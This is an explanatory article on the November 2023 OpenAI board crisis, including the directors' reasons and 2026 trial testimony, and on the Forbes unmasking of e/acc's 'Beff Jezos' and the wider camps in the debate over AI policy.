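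By Tuesday Altman was texting Microsoft's executives to ask which directors they could accept. In the unredacted thread, which GeekWire reported during the 2026 trial, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, a "strong strong no". Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to her and to another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his views. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Nadella posted that he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board".

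### Why the board fired him

With so little from the directors, people on X supplied their own explanations. Three of them spread widely, and later evidence bears on each.

#### An effective altruist coup

Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, and McCauley had been a trustee of one of the movement's main charities. In an essay for The Information, Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and accelerationists on X presented the firing as proof of what "decels" would do with power. Mowshowitz reported that people were predicting the affair would permanently discredit effective altruism and all concern about AI safety. He wrote that he had heard such predictions every week, but never so loudly.

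The evidence suggests that the effort to fire Altman started with Sutskever and Murati, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his worries to her, according to CBS News. *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also published in 2025, both trace the case against Altman to Sutskever and Murati. The New Yorker describes a dossier of about 70 pages of messages and documents, which Sutskever and others compiled at the board's request. D'Angelo also voted for the firing, and Altman's side then accepted him on the new board.

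The theory is more plausible as an explanation of how the directors behaved once staff revolted. They approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, about a possible merger. The remark about destroying the company came from the same weekend. Both suggest the directors were prepared to lose the business, which would fit a strong fear of AI catastrophe. But it would also fit their legal duty, since the nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity and owed investors no profit. People worried about existential risk made that point on X at the time, though most conceded that the board had handled the firing terribly.

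#### A dispute about safety

Before he took the job, Shear checked whether a safety dispute was behind the firing. When he started, he posted that "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear was openly afraid of AI, so he had no motive to play down a safety dispute, but he was relying on what the directors told him.

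The two sides also did not divide neatly over AI risk. Altman had signed a public statement warning of extinction from AI. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, posted that the board should resign.

Even so, Shear's word "specific" matters. In her deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Toner had said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These are complaints about honesty, but the directors thought they were being misled about safety, which a board that fears catastrophe has particular reason to mind. Altman's defenders often said after Shear's post that safety had nothing to do with the firing,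 but that is too simple.

#### A secret breakthrough

Shortly before he was fired, Altman told an audience that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". People on X had already connected this remark with the firing by 22 November, when Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. To many readers, it looked as if the directors had seen something frightening and tried to stop it.

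The Verge quickly quoted a person familiar with the matter who denied that the board had received any such letter. No one has shown that a breakthrough led to the firing, and none of the four people best placed to know, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, gave that as the reason in the reported 2026 testimony. But the rumour was roughly right about the research. The project was real, and Reuters later reported that it had been renamed Strawberry. It led to the o1 reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

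#### What the directors testified

Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Murati said Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

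In one of their examples, Toner and McCauley learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

Three of these four witnesses had made the decision and the fourth had helped make the case for it, so all had an interest in showing it was reasonable. Musk's lawyers also chose many of the exhibits to suit his claims. But the accounts agree with each other and with the two books, and a private email from that weekend supports them. Scott wrote to colleagues on the Sunday morning that Sutskever had been clashing more and more with Altman over several different things, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization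 is at stake* (2026). "Not consistently candid" seems to have been a fairly literal summary of the complaint, though much of X took it as code for something more dramatic.

According to the testimony, much of the evidence against Altman came from Murati and Sutskever, whose names were first and twelfth on the staff letter. That letter demanded Altman's return and protested that nobody had produced any evidence against him. Sutskever said he wanted to reunite the company, and Murati may have come to think that a collapse would be worse than Altman's return. Neither signature shows that the signer had decided the complaints were false.

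### Altman's answer, the investigation and the verdict

As part of the deal, Altman agreed to an investigation of the events around his firing, which the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings, and Altman rejoined the board. The firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that they had fired him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. This vindicated Altman less than some of his supporters thought, since conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. According to the New Yorker, WilmerHale produced no written report, so outsiders can't check how it weighed the evidence.

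Cross-examining Altman in May 2026, Musk's lawyer began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so", Altman replied. When the lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. California Insider reported that an earlier podcast interview also came up at the trial. In it, Altman had conceded that the board had the legal power to fire him, but said that "in practice it didn't quite work" and called this a governance failure of its own. Nadella called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city" and testified that nobody ever gave him a specific explanation beyond the phrase in the notice.

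The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission he had paid for, and Microsoft of helping them. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that the jury's role was advisory, that the judge would make the final decision, and that the defendants had argued, among other things, that Musk sued too late. That defence did not require Altman's lawyers to prove that he had been candid with the board in 2023, or the jury to decide whether the directors were right to fire him.

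## Forbes names the man behind "Beff Jezos"

On Friday 1 December 2023, ten days after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Forbes published *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* Its reporter, Emily Baker-White, identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In 2022 he had co-founded Extropic, an AI chip start-up that had raised $14.1 million but was still working largely in secret. The account had about 50,000 followers.

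Baker-White first matched details that Jezos had let slip with public facts about Verdon. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver then compared recordings of Jezos with talks by Verdon. Forbes reported that the speaker in one recording was nearly three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Forensic voice comparison normally produces a likelihood ratio:

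$$LR=\frac{P(\text{recordings}\mid\text{same speaker})}{P(\text{recordings}\mid\text{different speakers})}$$

The odds that the two voices belong to one man are this ratio multiplied by the odds you would have given before listening. If Jezos could have been any of eight billion people, a ratio of three million would still leave odds of about 2,700 to 1 against his being Verdon. If the biographical clues had already narrowed the candidates to a few hundred physicists, the same ratio would leave almost no doubt. The voice test was therefore good confirmation, but it could not have identified him by itself.

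Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos and gave Forbes an interview. He described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said Jezos's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified", in remarks that Studio Dirt reproduced. The next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name. According to NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, he wrote on X that this was "not the end, but a new beginning for e/acc" and that he could now use his credentials to speak for the movement elsewhere.

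### The dispute over doxxing

Doxxing usually means publishing someone's identity or private details without their consent, and by that definition Forbes doxxed Verdon. Some journalists use the word only for publishing addresses and phone numbers. Whether Forbes was right to name him is a separate question. Forbes argued that naming him was in the public interest because the persona had growing influence and had helped Extropic recruit staff and raise money.

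The angriest reply was Mike Solana's *Thot Police*, in the newsletter Pirate Wires. Solana argued that anonymous writers had shaped American politics since the country's founding, and that a man with an early-stage company and 50,000 followers was too unimportant to expose. He thought Verdon had done nothing wrong, and that Baker-White had instead hinted that he was racist by noting Nick Land's ties to the alt-right, without citing any racist posts by Verdon. Solana suspected that her real targets were Andreessen and Tan, and that the article was a warning to anonymous posters who sided with them.

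Some of e/acc's firmest opponents also condemned Forbes. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people should not dox even someone whose policies are "likely to kill you". He added that he had yet to see anyone defend the decision, though according to Solana, Alex Konrad, a Forbes journalist who contributed to the article, was defending it on X. Scott Alexander, who had taken down an earlier blog in 2020 because the New York Times planned to print his surname, blocked Baker-White on X and promised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* not to link to Forbes for at least a year.

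Solana's defence of anonymity holds for any pseudonymous account, because people with unpopular views and ordinary jobs will say less if a reporter might name them. Forbes's argument from influence is too general. It would justify naming anyone with enough readers, even though those readers can judge an argument about thermodynamics without knowing who wrote it.

The business connection, however, was particular to Verdon. He was telling the public that nobody should regulate AI while running a company that hoped to sell AI hardware, and most readers couldn't allow for that interest because they didn't know about it. This seems the best argument for the article, though not an overwhelming one, and it doesn't depend on any wrongdoing. If the persona helped Extropic find investors and staff, they presumably knew who he was, so he wasn't deceiving them. Forbes could also have reported that a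 chip founder ran the account without naming him, although people in the field might soon have guessed who it was.

Solana's claim that Verdon was too obscure to matter is hard to accept, because Andreessen had listed the account among his patron saints six weeks earlier and Solana himself described Jezos as e/acc's unofficial leader. Solana also complained that the article could have got Verdon fired, which is a serious risk for most anonymous posters but a smaller one for the founder of a company.

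The interview can't count as consent to being named, because Baker-White already knew who Verdon was. Solana reports that she nevertheless shared a post in which another journalist portrayed Verdon as happy to help reveal his own identity. But Solana goes too far in calling her approach "reputational extortion". A reporter should contact someone before naming him, and that message will frighten him even if it is polite.

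Alexander thought the voice software made this case worse than his own. He wrote that Forbes had "caught" Jezos that way, which overstates the software's role, since the biographical clues came first. His worry is still reasonable for other people who speak anonymously on podcasts, especially those who have also given talks under their own names.

Users tried to attach a Community Note, which X shows under a post when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. One proposed note accused Forbes of doxxing, called this unethical and sometimes criminal, and cited Wikipedia and two antivirus companies. Birdwatch Archive (2023), which keeps copies of notes, dates it to just after midnight, Universal Time, on 3 December. Four and a half hours later its status was "needs more ratings", and the archive lists no other status, so X was not showing it then and probably never did. Separate records in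 Birdwatch Archive show that one user rated an earlier note with the same wording helpful, and that another approved a note disputing the claim that Verdon had agreed to talk before Forbes knew his identity. The records don't show whether X displayed either of those notes.

Fortune (2025) reported on a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that more than 90 per cent of proposed notes on X never appear. Those that did took an average of more than 100 days in 2022 and 14 days in 2025, too slow for a quarrel that broke out over a weekend. A note was also poorly suited to this quarrel because everyone agreed that Forbes had printed the name and disagreed only about whether it should have.

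### From X to the podcasts

On 2 December, the day after the article, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual defence conference in California. She warned against "effective acceleration" (getting the name slightly wrong) and its move-fast-and-break-things attitude. "You can't break things when you are talking about AI", she said. Her department was responsible for the reporting rules in Biden's order, and the movement had begun as a newsletter only 19 months before. On 10 December Kevin Roose profiled the movement in the New York Times under the headline *This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go*.

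Verdon gave his account of the naming on 8 December in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), to a friendly panel that included his co-founder bayeslord. He was more selective about debating critics. According to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he refused Dwarkesh Patel's offer of a live debate without a moderator and accused Patel of crypto grift, and he had already backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He did later debate Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture.

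On 29 December Lex Fridman, one of the most popular podcasters in technology, introduced Verdon as the creator of effective accelerationism. Mowshowitz thought that acknowledging the identity and promoting the start-up was "totally the right strategic play", and it clearly worked. That doesn't vindicate Forbes, because an anonymous poster without Verdon's investors, research record at Google and famous supporters might have lost a job and gained nothing.

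### More than two camps

By mid-December the press had reduced the argument over AI to two camps. NBC Chicago presented it as "e/acc vs. decels" and dated it to 2021, a year before e/acc existed. The same article quoted Christine Parthemore, a former Pentagon official who fit neither camp. She feared mass deaths if AI oversaw nuclear weapons, but she also said, "Slowing down is not part of the solution set."

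Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed an alternative in an essay of 27 November, *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that technology had mostly been good for people, but thought AI called for unusual care because it could become more capable than humans. He called his position "d/acc", with the d standing mainly for defence. He argued that if societies first sped up technologies that make attacks harder, rather than those that favour attackers, they would be less vulnerable when more dangerous inventions arrived. His examples of defensive technologies included vaccines and air filtering against pandemics, more secure software, and Community Notes against misinformation.

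It is often hard to tell what counts as defensive. An air filter can't hurt anyone, but an AI model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Building defences first also doesn't settle whether to slow the development of the largest models. In January 2025, Buterin suggested that the world prepare to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if a critical moment came. That would be much more drastic than the six-month pause on the most powerful models that an open letter had demanded in March 2023.

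Emmett Shear had drawn a different map just before OpenAI's board hired him. PYMNTS's *What Does it Mean to be Good for Humanity?* dates his chart to Friday 17 November, while Vice puts it a day later. It sorted people by two questions: whether AI is about as important as the internet or a million times more powerful, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. With the examples he gave later, it looks like this:

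| | Speed up | Slow down or regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is another internet** | Techno-optimists such as Andreessen | Left-wing critics of Big Tech |
| **AI is vastly more powerful** | The original e/acc | People who fear extinction |

Segan interviewed Emmett Shear about it in *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*. Shear said that people in the bottom row mostly agree about what AI will do but differ on whether it would be bad for machines to replace humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on extinction from AI, said much the same of Jezos and wondered what the two would debate. Andreessen wants the same policy as e/acc but expects less drastic effects from AI.

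A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay objected that the two sides do disagree about facts, because e/acc's founders trust market competition to keep AI from killing people. The founders' writings support the commenter, but they also support Shear, since the founders were content for machines to succeed humans eventually. It therefore makes sense to ask an accelerationist which of these claims he believes before arguing with him.

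Shear himself was hard to place. In an August post that Dazed (2023) quoted, he called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. His chart also has no square for Buterin, who wanted to speed up some technologies and be careful with another.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) criticised a different two-way division, between AI ethics researchers and people working on the risk of losing control of AI. They list e/acc and d/acc among many other groups, including security professionals, regulators and the open-source community. Drawing on research into political conflict, they argue that sorting people into two sides makes destructive fights more likely. One remedy they suggest is "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side. Alexander and Mowshowitz had done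 this when they defended Jezos's anonymity, but it did little to improve the general tone, which Mowshowitz thought had become far worse since the OpenAI crisis. Tensions were still high enough in 2024 that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had given them feedback.

The division into two camps roughly matched the alliances on X. It helped predict whose posts someone shared, but not what they expected AI to do. The Independent described e/acc as "deliberately fragmented", with supporters who felt no need to agree on every point and cared more about what they opposed. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of people who used the label shared Jezos's readiness to see AI replace humanity.

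### e/acc after 2023

Alexey Guzey, a writer on science and technology, predicted in December 2023 that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. It lasted longer, partly because the label came to mean something less specific. Shear told Segan that investors such as Tan had adopted it because they liked technology and disliked regulation, not because they wanted a machine god. He thought they had so much more influence than Jezos that their meaning would prevail and e/acc would become ordinary techno-optimism.

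When Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, people in the industry welcomed the result in roughly that spirit. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box looked forward to less red tape. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, a victory that accelerationists had not won by posting in 2023.

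Extropic, meanwhile, began to show hardware. An ordinary chip spends energy suppressing random electrical noise so that each bit stays at 0 or 1. Extropic's circuits use the noise. Each probabilistic bit, or p-bit, keeps flipping between 0 and 1, and the chip sets how often it lands on 1:

$$P(1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is an adjustable input. At $x=0$ the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a large positive $x$ makes it almost always 1. If each bit's input depends on its neighbours, the whole array can draw random samples from a complicated probability distribution, which some generative AI models need to do constantly. In October 2025 the company presented a development kit called XTR-0, along with an analysis estimating that chips of this design could match graphics processors on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Engineers can test that projection,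 but it covers a much smaller task than running a large language model.

The political alliance held up less well. In July 2026, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* described the disappointment of people who had expected more from Trump. "Decel" was an exaggeration, since Trump's order that June made early government access to new models voluntary. Tan had defended e/acc as nonpartisan in 2023, but Verdon, its best-known voice, had become openly partisan. In November 2026, Wired reported on a post in which he accused the Democratic Party of allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

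Accelerationists never had much public support. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, sponsored the poll, and its wording may have shifted the results somewhat, but probably not enough to close a 64-point gap. Mowshowitz warned in December 2023 that anyone who framed the choice as "e/acc vs. decel" was in for "a rude awakening" outside Silicon Valley and its part of Twitter.
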